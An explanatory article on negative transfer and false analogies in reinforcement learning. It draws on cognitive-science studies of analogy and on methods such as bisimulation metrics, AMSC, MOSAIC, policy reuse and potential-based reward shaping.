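# When agents reuse past solutions on tasks that only look similar

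## What is a false analogy between two tasks?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and gets better at choosing them with experience. It seldom meets exactly the same situation twice, so it often reuses what worked on an earlier task that looks similar. A false analogy is a match between two tasks based on visible features that do not determine which action is right.

An agent has found the exit at the left end of a corridor in ten tasks in a row. The eleventh corridor looks identical, with the same grey walls and length, so the agent goes left again, but this time the exit is on the right.

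Each corridor is a task. A task has states (here, the places where the agent can stand), actions (step left, step right), rules for what follows each action, and a goal or reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives, say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and after ten corridors the agent's policy is to step left everywhere. In reinforcement learning, an agent arrives at its policy by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that have brought more reward. In continual learning, tasks arrive one after another and the same agent must keep learning throughout. Transfer means using anything learned on a source task (any of the first ten corridors) on a target task (the eleventh), and transfer learning is the study of methods for doing this well.

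The agent's first step to the left is reasonable, because all ten exits it had seen were on the left. If nothing in view distinguishes the new corridor from the earlier ones, a policy that uses only the current view cannot be right in both. The damage depends on how long the agent keeps pressing against the left-hand wall and on the consequences of a wrong turn. The mistake would be worse if a sign had hung over the right-hand door all along, because the agent would have had the information it needed and ignored it. For the analogy to be sound, the corridors would need to share features that are relevant to where the exit is.

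### Measuring the harm

Negative transfer occurs when an agent's performance on the target task with transfer, minus its performance without transfer, is below zero. Measuring it requires a no-reuse baseline, in which the same agent attempts the same task without access to its past experience. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether reuse caused a bad result. An agent that fails in the eleventh corridor may fail because the corridor is long and dark, and an agent with no past experience might have failed there too.

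Forgetting is a different fault, in which an agent performs worse on an earlier task after learning a later one. For example, the agent might finally learn to go right in the eleventh corridor, then return to the first and go right there too, which harms its performance on the source task. An agent that stored a separate policy for every corridor would forget nothing, but it could still start the eleventh by copying the policy from the tenth.

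Researchers in continual reinforcement learning often report a forward-transfer score:

forward transfer = (AUC − baseline AUC) / (1 − baseline AUC)

AUC is the area under the learning curve, which plots the agent's success rate against training time. If both axes run from 0 to 1, the area equals the average success rate over training. Suppose two agents each get 100 attempts at the eleventh corridor. The newcomer fails 10 times and succeeds in the other 90 attempts, for an AUC of 0.9. The experienced agent goes left and fails 80 times, then succeeds in the last 20 attempts, for an AUC of 0.2. The experienced agent's AUC minus the newcomer's is −0.7. The forward-transfer score is (0.2 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), which is −7.

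The jump occurs because the denominator is the room for improvement that the newcomer left, which here is very small. The highest possible score is 1, which means success from the first attempt onwards, but scores can fall far below −1. An agent that never succeeds scores −1 against a baseline of 0.5, −9 against a baseline of 0.9 and −99 against a baseline of 0.99. The loss of 0.7 that gave −7 above would give about −2.3 if the newcomer's result had been 0.7 and the experienced agent's 0.

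The same asymmetry affects averages over many tasks. A single −7 cancels seven perfect scores of 1, so one easy task with a bad start can make a good average mediocre. The score also doesn't distinguish slow learning from failure to learn. In the example, both agents reach the exit every time by the hundredth attempt, so the −7 reflects a delay. When a score is strongly negative, it helps to check the two AUCs behind it and the success rate at the end of training.

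### Surface and structural similarity

Two corridors can have similar walls and the same length, even though neither feature has anything to do with where the exit is. Structure-mapping theory, which Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, distinguishes this kind of resemblance from analogy. It describes a person's knowledge of a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute describes one thing ("x is large"). A relation connects two or more things ("x revolves around y"), and a higher-order relation connects relations to one another, as when one event causes the next. In this theory, an analogy is a match of relations. The atom is analogous to the solar system because lighter bodies circle a heavier one in both, even though the nucleus is not hot and yellow like the sun.

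*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of similarity. Milk is like water in both attributes and relations, heat is like water only in relations, and a gleaming glass tabletop shares little with water beyond its appearance. Under the theory's principle of systematicity, people prefer to carry over relations linked by a higher-order relation, such as cause, and leave isolated facts behind.

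Surface similarity is likeness in wording, appearance or objects, while structural similarity is likeness in the relations between actions, outcomes and goals that make a solution work. The eleventh corridor looks like the other ten, but stepping left does not lead to the exit, and the old policy depended on that relation. The corridor still has an exit at one end and none at the other, like the rest, so the policy "try one end, and if there is no exit, try the other" would have carried over. Whether two tasks match in structure therefore depends partly on what the agent means to reuse.

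Two word problems from *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy* (Novick and Holyoak, 1991) show the opposite of a false analogy, because their stories have nothing in common but the arithmetic is the same. In one, a couple is buying plants for a vegetable garden and needs the smallest number that leaves 2 over in groups of 10, 4 or 5 and none over in groups of 6. In the other, a marching band of between 45 and 200 students has 1 left over in groups of 12, 8 or 3 and none in groups of 5. Both can be solved by finding the lowest common multiple of the group sizes that leave the same remainder, adding that remainder to each of its multiples in turn, and stopping at the first total that meets the other conditions. The garden has 42 plants and the band has 145 students.

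An attempt to reuse a solution can fail even when the analogy is true. Novick and Holyoak gave some students hints that spelled out which parts of the garden problem corresponded to which parts of the band problem. Students with a correct mapping still did not always solve the new problem, because adapting the old procedure to it was a separate and major difficulty.

People also miss good analogies because the surface differs. In studies by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would, at full strength, also kill the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. About 10% of people found it unaided, about 30% after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75% once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Most people who read the story had the solution in memory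 but did not retrieve it without the hint. In experiments by Bassok and Holyoak (1989), students who had learned a physics topic almost never applied it to algebra problems with the same structure. Transfer from algebra to physics was far better, but it declined when the physics problems were embedded in a discussion of motion.

### How look-alike problems mislead people

Abraham Luchins ran the classic experiment on misplaced reuse in 1942. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C, of fixed capacity. One group began with five practice problems whose only solution was B − A − 2C. For example, to get 100 units with jars of 21, 127 and 3, they could fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. A control group skipped the practice. Both groups then tried problems that could be solved by the practised method or a shorter one. With jars of 15,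 39 and 3 units, for instance, both B − A − 2C and A + C give 18. Most of the practised group used the longer method, while virtually everyone in the control group used the shorter one.

In the earlier problems, the habit led only to a little extra pouring. Luchins also included a problem that the practised method could not solve, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised method gives 42, while A − C gives 25 in one step. This is a full false analogy because the problem looks like the earlier ones but the old solution is wrong. Language models make a comparable error on familiar puzzles with one detail altered. In later classroom work by Luchins and Edith Luchins, 58% of schoolchildren failed this problem under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters timed the test and told the children that it would affect their grades, 97% failed (95 of 98). These rates overstate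 the harm from practice because they include children who would have failed without it, but such failures are less likely to explain the rise under pressure. A written warning, "Don't be blind", led more than half of the practised group to use the simplest solution on the remaining problems.

Luchins's volunteers had the old method fresh in mind. In ordinary life, people must first remember a past case, and experiments by Gentner and colleagues separated what makes people remember a case from what makes it a sound guide. In one experiment, 36 students at the University of Illinois read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that each one reminded them of. One of the original stories was about Karla, a hawk who gives a hunter some of her feathers for his arrows, after which he promises never to shoot at hawks again. Some students later read a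 version about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour and so wins peace. Others read a version with similar characters but the opposite lesson, in which an eagle gives her feathers away first and then dies from a bolt fitted with them.

Separate groups of students rated each pair of stories for soundness, meaning how well one could predict the second story from the first, and for overall similarity.

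| New story's relation to the original | What the two share | Originals recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall match | Objects, events, causal plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface match | Objects, events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | Events, causal plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events only | Events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared characters and settings more than quadrupled recall, while a shared plot hardly changed it. Soundness, however, depended mainly on shared plot, and across the 80 pairings it had almost no correlation with recall (0.008). Students could tell a good guide from a bad one when they had both stories in front of them, but they recalled good and bad guides almost equally often when the characters and settings matched. Recall of analogies varied between experiments, from 44% in the first to 7% in the third, but surface matches were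 recalled more often each time. In the third experiment, even stories that shared only their objects prompted more recall than true analogies did, 17% against 7%. In one such pair, both stories involved weak countries beside a strong one, but the countries were at war in the first story and competing for tourists in the second.

A fourth experiment tested whether readers had taken in the plots at all. Students chose which of two new stories better matched one they had read a week before. They picked the story with the right plot 82% of the time when both had familiar kinds of characters, but only 55% of the time, no better than chance, when neither did. The students had remembered the plots but couldn't retrieve them when the characters were unfamiliar.

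Gentner and colleagues built a computer model of this pattern called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". A fast first pass counts how often each concept occurs in the new story and in every stored one, combines the counts into a single score for each pair, and keeps the best match and any others within 10% of it. A slower second pass then lines up the relations in the stories and rejects many of the remaining matches. The design's weakness is that the second pass cannot recover a good match that the first pass dropped. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) still held that surface similarities such as characters and settings drive most remindings, though people make some relational ones unprompted.

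A false analogy can lead people to solve a problem incorrectly, as Brian Ross showed in a 1984 experiment. *Abstract Knowledge and Reliance on Similarity in Statistical Problem Solving* (Micco, 1993) describes the experiment in detail. Ross taught novices some principles of elementary probability, each with a worked example, such as one about film-magazine readers picking out baby photographs of actresses. The novices gave more correct answers when a test problem's story resembled the example for the same principle than when its story was unrelated to the examples. They gave fewer correct answers than with an unrelated story when the story resembled the example for a different but related principle. In a later experiment, Ross gave people the correct formula and asked them only to fill in the numbers, but similar stories still led them to apply it incorrectly. If golfers had supplied a given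 variable in the example, people tended to use fishermen for that variable in the test, even when the fishermen belonged elsewhere in the formula.

People differ in which things they find similar. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes two experiments in which people arranged animals by how alike they seemed, sometimes putting snakes with worms. The closer learners had placed an animal to the ladybird, the more readily they accepted that ladybirds undergo metamorphosis. In 1988, Laura Novick tested how expertise affects the use of similar problems in mathematics. Her "experts" were college students with high scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American admissions test, not professional mathematicians. Students studied several problems before attempting a new one. One of the studied problems resembled the new problem on the surface but had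 a different solution, while another looked different but had the same solution. Both experts and novices often started with the problem that looked similar, but the experts abandoned it sooner. This suggests that knowledge helps people reject a misleading match more than it helps them avoid thinking of one.

The check is not reliable either. Micco trained half of a group of students until they showed they understood the probability principles, then gave them problems whose stories resembled a training example that used a different principle. Even these students used the wrong procedure more often than when the story was new. Micco's explanation is that people who understand a rule may still use a remembered example as a shortcut to save effort. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) used three experiments with word-association puzzles to study problems whose answer lies outside the area where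 an expert would naturally look. On such problems, extensive knowledge may itself keep the solver searching in the wrong place.

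## How does an agent judge that a new task resembles an old one?

A learning agent can compare a new task with its old ones using a similarity measure, which scores how alike two tasks are. The agent may compare the tasks' rules, the policies or values learned on them, samples of experience, or written descriptions. Some agents skip this estimate, try out old policies and keep whichever earns the most reward. Each approach needs different data and misses different things.

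### Rewards and the effects of actions

The most thorough measures compare the rules of the two tasks directly. One of them, the bisimulation metric, counts two states as close if every action brings a similar reward in both and leads on to states that are themselves close. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, gave a formal version for states that belong to different tasks. For a state s in task 1 and a state t in task 2, the distance is

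d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a))

R is the reward for taking action a, and P is the probability distribution over the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later differences count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the states, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance d between the states. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the computation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances barely change. If γ is 0.9 and rewards differ by at most 1, the error after 50 rounds is at most about 0.05.

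Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, one step from either end, and a step in either direction ends the attempt. Stepping left earns a reward of 1 in the old corridor and 0 in the new one, so the distance between the two starting states is 1, although the corridors look identical. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is never smaller than the difference between two states' best total rewards, and a related result limits how much a transferred policy can lose. A small distance therefore guarantees similar best totals, but states with similar best totals can still have different best actions. The best total is 1 in both corridors, but the agent has to step right to earn it in the new one.

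The formula compares only actions that have the same name, so it does not count the similarity between a corridor and its mirror image, where the old policy would work if left and right were swapped. The measure also needs the complete rewards and transition probabilities of both tasks, and an agent that had those for the new task could calculate the best policy without reusing anything. The calculation is also slow. *Inter-Task Similarity for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Tasks* (Arredondo Serrano, Martínez Carranza and Sucar Succar, 2021) lists a running time for the standard single-task metric that grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the work by more than 16.

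Another version, described in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), compares states under one fixed policy. The score therefore excludes differences that appear only after actions the policy never takes. For example, if the policy always steps left, what lies behind a door on the right doesn't affect the score.

*Effects of Task Similarity on Policy Transfer with Selective Exploration* (Narayan and Leong, 2019) proposes a lighter measure for tasks with the same states and actions. The agent runs a few episodes of the target task to estimate where each action leads. For each state-action pair, it then calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between the old and new distributions over next states. This distance is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no outcome in common. A step function determines which distances count,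 and the total is roughly the number of places where the environment has changed. In a navigation experiment with one source task and three targets, transfer hurt performance on the target least like the source and improved it on the closest one.

Three targets are too few to establish a trend. The measure also leaves out rewards, so if every step leads to the same place in two corridors, the measured difference is zero even when the rewards are at opposite ends. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. It gives the same score to a step that always lands one square off and one that always lands ten squares off, whereas the Wasserstein distance gives them different scores.

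### Learned policies and values

An agent that has learned something about both tasks can instead compare what it learned on each. Arredondo Serrano and colleagues review two such measures. One is how often the policies learned for the two tasks choose the same action. The other is the average squared difference between the learned values, where a value is the total reward the agent expects after taking a given action in a given state. Both measures closely approximated how much transfer would have sped up learning once the agent had fully learned the target task, but both failed when it had only partly learned it. An agent deciding what to reuse has usually learned little or nothing about the target, so it usually can't rely on these measures to choose.

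Counting the states where two policies choose the same action treats every disagreement alike, so two policies that match in 99 states out of 100 look almost the same even if they differ at the edge of a cliff. This count is also misleading if the agent starts with a copy of an old policy, because at first the agent is comparing that policy with itself. Comparing values can make two tasks with the same solution look far apart, because doubling every reward doubles the values without changing the best actions.

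### Samples of experience and written descriptions

Samples of a task are easier to obtain than its full rules. The agent logs its states, actions and rewards, and a program turns a batch of these records into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the task. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

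A score based on samples cannot reflect parts of the task that the agent has not reached. The agent's records from the eleventh corridor match those from the first ten until it reaches one end. Unskilled behaviour can also make different tasks look alike, since two unskilled agents that bump into walls produce much the same data whatever their goals are. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent false positives, with "deceptively similar embeddings", in comparisons of poorly trained policies.

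An agent can compare tasks by their written descriptions without any practice. A language model or a word count turns each description into a list of numbers, and the agent compares the lists by their cosine. *FAST* (2025) also mentions methods that use visual and textual features from a video of the environment. With word counts, "leave by the left door" and "leave by the right door" share four of their five words and have a cosine of 0.8. "Exit on the left" means the same as the first instruction, but their cosine is only 0.45. Embeddings from language models handle synonyms much better, though a single word that reverses the goal can still make little difference to the score. Some systems therefore add tags for the operation a task requires. A fact that the description omits, such as which door is locked, cannot affect the score.

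Cosine similarity and the bisimulation metric give the same number whichever task comes first, but transfer often works better in one direction than the other, as it did between algebra and physics for Bassok and Holyoak's students. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) uses a score that depends on which task is the target, so the similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A.

### How AMSC selects old policies

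Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition (AMSC) uses similarity to decide both which old policies to reuse and how strongly. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, designed it for agents that meet tasks one after another. All the agent's policies share one neural network whose connection weights never change. For each task, the agent learns a score for every connection, and the network uses only those scoring zero or more. This on-off pattern, called the task's mask, determines the policy. When a task ends, AMSC freezes the scores and adds them to a library, so later learning cannot overwrite them.

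On each new task, the procedure is:

1. The agent starts with fresh scores and no help from the library. Once it has enough experience, it draws a batch of samples (128 on one benchmark and 1,024 on another), each of which contains a state, an action and a reward.
2. AMSC compares the batch with 50 reference points, which it chose at random at the start and keeps for every task. It finds the cheapest way to match the reference points to the samples, where cost is squared distance, and records how far and in what direction each point has to move. These movements form the embedding.
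3. It averages the new embedding with the previous one to smooth out chance variation between batches.
4. It calculates the cosine between this embedding and the stored embedding of every finished task.
5. It converts the cosines to z-scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. A function called sparsemax turns the z-scores into weights that add up to 1, and sets the weights of poor matches to exactly 0.
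7. AMSC blends the scores. If it has selected m old policies, the new task's own scores get a weight of 1/(m + 1). The old policies share the remaining m/(m + 1) in proportion to their sparsemax weights. The network then uses the connections whose blended scores are zero or more.

AMSC repeats the selection as the agent gains experience, but training changes only the new task's scores.

In a one-dimensional example of the embedding, with reference points at 0 and 1, a batch with samples at 2 and 5 moves the points by 2 and 4. A batch at 3 and 4 moves them by 3 and 3, and the cosine between the two lists of movements is 0.95. A batch at 4 and 9 moves them by 4 and 8, and its cosine with the first list is exactly 1 because cosine ignores length. AMSC also rescales the states in each batch to a common average and spread, so a task with uniformly brighter images looks the same. AMSC's main version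 leaves out the next state, so an action's effect enters the embedding only through the states the agent later visits.

Suppose four old tasks have cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with the new one. Their z-scores are about 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46, and sparsemax gives them weights of 0.68, 0.32, 0 and 0. With two policies selected, the new task's own scores make up a third of the blend, and the two old policies make up 0.46 and 0.21 of it. If every cosine were a tenth as large, so that the best match was only 0.09, the z-scores and weights would be the same.

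Once retrieval has started, AMSC always reuses at least one old policy, because the sparsemax weights add up to 1 and so at least one must be positive. If m old policies have positive weights, their combined share of the blend is m/(m + 1), which is half with one policy, two-thirds with two and four-fifths with four. On the second task in a sequence, the library contains a single policy, which gets half of the blend however little the two tasks have in common. If several old tasks tie at the top of the ranking, AMSC selects them all and leaves even less for the new policy, although they may all be poor matches.

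The new scores can still change, and a large enough score can switch a connection on or off against the old policies' combined score, so an old policy with a weight of one half does not necessarily control half of the agent's behaviour. The agent can learn to correct a bad selection, but it has to overcome the old scores in the blend. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when to abstain to future work, as Narayan and Leong did seven years earlier.

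The method also has a feedback loop, because the blended policy collects the experience that AMSC uses for its next similarity estimate. An agent that copies an old policy tends to visit the states and take the actions that were common in the old task, which could make the two tasks look more alike. The set of chosen policies hardly changed between selections in the experiments. This stability is good if the first choice was right, but it could also cause a wrong choice to persist.

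### Similarity and measured transfer

Nath and colleagues measured how useful the old policies were separately from how similar the tasks looked. For each pair of tasks, they trained an agent on the target with and without the source policy and took the difference in AUC, the average success over training. They used two benchmarks, CT-graph and MiniGrid. In CT-graph, the agent chooses a branch at each fork of a tree and earns a reward only at one end point. Its 28 tasks form four families, each with its own images, and the solution to a shorter tree is the beginning of the solution to the next longer one. The 16 MiniGrid tasks are chains of two to five rooms and also form four families, each with its own symbols for walls, doors and floors.

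Similarity predicted transfer imperfectly. Its correlation with benefit was 0.67 on the deeper CT-graph tasks and 0.48 on MiniGrid, so it accounted for a little under half of the variation in benefit on CT-graph and less than a quarter on MiniGrid. On CT-graph, the policies that AMSC regularly selected raised AUC by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.02 for the others, and none of the regularly selected policies did harm. On MiniGrid, the averages were 0.49 and 0.15, and AMSC regularly selected only 19 of the 47 pairs in which the old policy would have helped. The measured benefits came from a single training run of each source policy, so some of the mismatch between similarity and benefit may be chance.

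To test whether the choice of policies mattered, the researchers replaced AMSC's selection with random old policies and kept their number and weights the same. Performance fell sharply:

| How the agent chose old policies | CT-graph AUC | CT-graph forward transfer | MiniGrid AUC | MiniGrid forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Measured benefit of each pair | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
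| Random choice | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No reuse | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Choosing old policies by their measured benefit did no better than AMSC, perhaps because the measurement tested each policy alone, while AMSC blends several. Even randomly chosen policies did somewhat better on average than none, which suggests that a wrong choice does little harm on these benchmarks.

CT-graph is also a favourable test because tasks with the same images have overlapping solutions, so an agent that judged only by appearance would choose well. The benchmark has no near-miss pairs, in which two tasks look almost the same but need different actions. MiniGrid comes a little closer, since one family displays walls as yellow keys and another displays floors as yellow keys. The correlation was lower on MiniGrid, although the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Neither result shows how AMSC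 would handle the eleventh corridor.

A similarity score that predicts transfer may still predict forgetting poorly. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents to navigate pairs of graphs and found that similarity alone had no statistically significant effect on how much they forgot.

AMSC did worse on Continual World, a sequence of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its forward-transfer score was −1.21, even though its average AUC of 0.48 was higher than the 0.41 of agents that learned each task from scratch. This is possible because small losses on easy tasks can dominate the forward-transfer average. For example, AMSC had an AUC of 0.95 on both the faucet-closing and handle-pressing tasks, but its forward-transfer scores on them were −3.27 and −4.67.

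The first task, hammering, scored −1.62 when the library was still empty, so reuse cannot have caused that loss. A network with masks may learn more slowly than the ordinary network in the baseline. Whatever the cause, the −1.21 does not measure negative transfer alone.

The last task, in which the arm pulls out a peg sideways, gives better evidence of a problem with reuse. AMSC had an AUC of 0.62, while a rival method, Mask-BLC, reached 0.92 and did better in all seven runs. AMSC applies one blend of old and new policies to every layer of the network, while Mask-BLC learns a separate blend for each layer, starting with half of the weight on the new policy. On this task, AMSC gave old policies 0.78 of the weight, against 0.46 for Mask-BLC. Mask-BLC's final weight on the new policy was about 0.87 in the middle layers, averaged over the later tasks, but only 0.01 in the layer that outputs the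 action. The old policies may have been relevant but too heavily weighted, or useful only in some layers. Over the whole sequence of tasks, the difference in AUC between the two methods was small enough to be chance.

### Fixed thresholds and relative ranking

AMSC ranks old tasks against one another, so its choice depends on which other tasks are in the library. MOSAIC, the method in which Nath and colleagues encountered the deceptive embeddings, instead uses an absolute threshold that each task must pass on its own. Several agents learn different tasks at the same time and can request one another's policies. An agent accepts a policy only if the cosine between the two tasks is above 0.5 and the other agent is performing better. If no policy passes, the agent reuses nothing and continues alone. On 28 CT-graph tasks, agents that shared policies this way failed on 2 tasks on average, compared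 with 18 for agents that learned in isolation.

The performance condition screens out poorly trained policies but does not detect false analogies, because it measures how well the other agent performs on its own task, not how well its policy would do on the new one. A policy with a perfect record of going left in the tenth corridor would pass easily. MOSAIC weights reused policies more cautiously than AMSC does. It initially gives at least half of the weight to the receiving agent's own policy, and more if that policy is already doing well, whereas AMSC gives at least half to the old policies. Training then adjusts MOSAIC's weights.

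In the 2026 comparison, MOSAIC chose only from policies that the same agent had learned earlier. Its AUC was 0.81 on CT-graph and 0.29 on MiniGrid, compared with 0.94 and 0.73 for AMSC. Its forward-transfer score on Continual World was −4.76. MOSAIC's ability to abstain did not prevent these poor results, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because MOSAIC also updates its selection less often and learns its blending weights through training.

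The meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.5 depends on the embedding. With one embedding, nearly every pair of tasks might exceed it because the observations all have the same format, while with another hardly any would. Relative ranking avoids this problem because it uses only the order and spacing of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the best match is good enough. A designer could rank the old tasks and reject any below a minimum score, but would still have to set that minimum, ideally by measuring which similarity scores went with useful transfer.

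### Similarity functions written by language models

A language model can also write the similarity function. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Similarity-Driven Weighting by Large Models*, Huang, Shan and Li (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and GLM4-9B information about the tasks and parts of the training code. Each model wrote one function that scores how similar a task is to the previous one, and others that use the score to set how much old data the agent replays and how strongly training penalises departures from the old policy. The models wrote this code once, before training began.

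The three models' functions compare different things. GPT-4o's function returns three separate similarity scores for the images, the action probabilities and the agent's estimates of future reward. GPT-3.5's function joins the image, the action scores, the value estimate and the total reward into one long list, then computes the cosine similarity between two such lists. A raw Atari frame contains 100,800 numbers, while the game has at most 18 actions, so unless the program shrinks the image greatly, this score mostly measures whether the pixels match.

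The code that converts similarity into settings has problems of its own. GPT-3.5's functions use hard cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.8. The replay setting is about 0.9 for a similarity of 0.79, but it jumps to 1 at 0.8, and nothing in the published code ties that boundary to evidence about transfer. Huang and colleagues intended similar tasks to get more old data, but GPT-4o's formula does the opposite:

replay ratio = 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − similarity²)

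This falls from 1 for unrelated tasks to 0.8 for identical ones. GLM4-9B's formula depends on the logarithm of the similarity, which is never positive for scores between 0 and 1. The code then raises any result below 0.5 to 0.5, so the replay ratio is always 0.5, regardless of similarity.

The overall method still performed well. On 15 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, the GPT-4o version scored 0.290 for transfer on the researchers' own scale, compared with 0.217 for the best of five existing methods. The GLM4-9B version scored only 0.134 for transfer, but its task performance was almost identical to GPT-4o's (−0.152 and −0.151), even though its replay ratio never changed. Good overall results are therefore weak evidence that the similarity function works as intended. Nath and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmarks and measured forward transfer of 0.73 on CT-graph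 and 0.02 on MiniGrid. Evaluating each function at similarities of 0, 0.5 and 1 before training would have revealed both the reversed formula and the constant one.

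## How are agents rewarded for reuse, and when does the reward favour the wrong choice?

Some agents earn reward only for the task itself, so an old policy is useful only if it helps them earn more. Others also earn extra reward, called a reuse bonus, for using old behaviour. The bonus can speed up learning, but if it is too large, an agent earns more by reusing a solution that often fails than by working out a new one that nearly always succeeds.

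### Choosing old policies by their returns

Probabilistic Policy Reuse gives the agent no extra reward for reusing a policy. The method, from *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006), is designed for an agent that has a library of old policies and meets new goals in the same environment. At each step, the agent follows an old policy with probability ψ. Otherwise, it takes either the best action under its new policy or a random one.

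In the experiments, ψ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% after every step, so the old policy chooses most actions early in each attempt and the new policy chooses most of them later. By the 14th step, the old policy chooses about half of the actions, and the rest are split equally between the new policy and random moves. By the 50th step, about 8% of actions come from the old policy, 84% from the new one and 7% from random moves. The mixture affects what the agent experiences but not which policy it is trying to learn, because the underlying algorithm (Q-learning) can learn one policy while the agent follows another.

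Fernández and Veloso tested the method on a simulated robot in an office with 15 rooms. The robot earned 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps, discounted so that later arrivals earned less. When it reused a policy for a different goal in the same room, its average reward passed 0.15 within 100 attempts. A robot that learned from scratch and always took the action it rated highest had barely reached 0.1 after 2,000 attempts. Two policies for very different goals kept the average below 0.05, which is negative transfer. Because ψ returns to 1 at the start of each attempt, the robot set off towards the wrong place every time.

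An agent with several old policies has to find out which one helps. It records the average reward W from attempts with each old policy and from attempts with the new policy alone, then chooses a policy for the next attempt with probability proportional to e^(τW). τ starts at 0, which makes all policies equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per attempt. After 200 attempts, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose a policy as one whose average is 0.1 lower. After 1,000 attempts, it is about 150 times as likely.

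This procedure measures similarity by trying out the old policies, so a corridor that looks identical does not mislead the robot for long. When the library held only three unhelpful policies, the robot learned about as fast as one that started from scratch and always took its highest-rated action. Trying out the policies involves some failed attempts, which matter little in a simulator but could matter a great deal if a wrong turn breaks something.

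The robot also used returns to decide what to store. In one version, it discarded a new policy if reusing an old one had earned at least a quarter as much reward as the new one. After 50 tasks, its library held about 14 policies, roughly one per room. Its average reward was above 0.2, compared with about 0.12 for learning every task from scratch.

Early returns can still mislead, because a policy that improves quickly at first may then stop improving. *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity* (Bossens and Sobey, 2022) therefore chooses policies by their average reward on a task over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent is told which task it is facing, so it does not have to recognise the task from its appearance.

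### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping guides an agent by adding an extra reward to the task's own. The simplest way to encourage reuse is to give a fixed bonus whenever the agent repeats what it did before, but this can change which policy is best.

Suppose a corridor has three squares and the agent starts in the middle. Stepping right earns 1 and ends the attempt, but the old policy always stepped left. A designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step that the old policy would have taken. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, an agent that keeps stepping left, even once it is against the wall, collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, totalling 2. Stepping right earns only 1, so the best policy is now to go left and stay at the wall. Any bonus above 0.1 has this effect, or above 0.01 if the discount factor is 0.99.

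Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ gives each state a number, which can be any guess about how promising the state is. At each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the new state and decreases by the potential of the old one. Over a whole attempt, these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, provided that the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends. The agent's actions don't affect this remainder, so it gives no policy an advantage.

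In the three-square corridor, shaping leaves the right-hand exit better by 1, even though the reward for the first step left seems to encourage the old mistake. Suppose the potential is 1 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 0 at the exit. The first step left earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, but each further push against the wall earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. If the agent keeps pushing forever, its discounted total is −0.5. Stepping right earns the exit reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −0.5, for a total of 0.5. Without shaping, the totals for left and right would be 0 and 1, so shaping lowers both by 0.5.

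The theorem also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any shaping reward that lacks this form may make a worse policy look best. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to this cause.

The guarantee covers the best policy but not how quickly the agent finds it. A potential based on a false analogy can slow learning. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that a very large potential can also overwhelm the task's own reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential to set its initial value estimates. A potential-based reward for reuse therefore acts like an initial guess that the old solution is right, and experience can overturn that guess.

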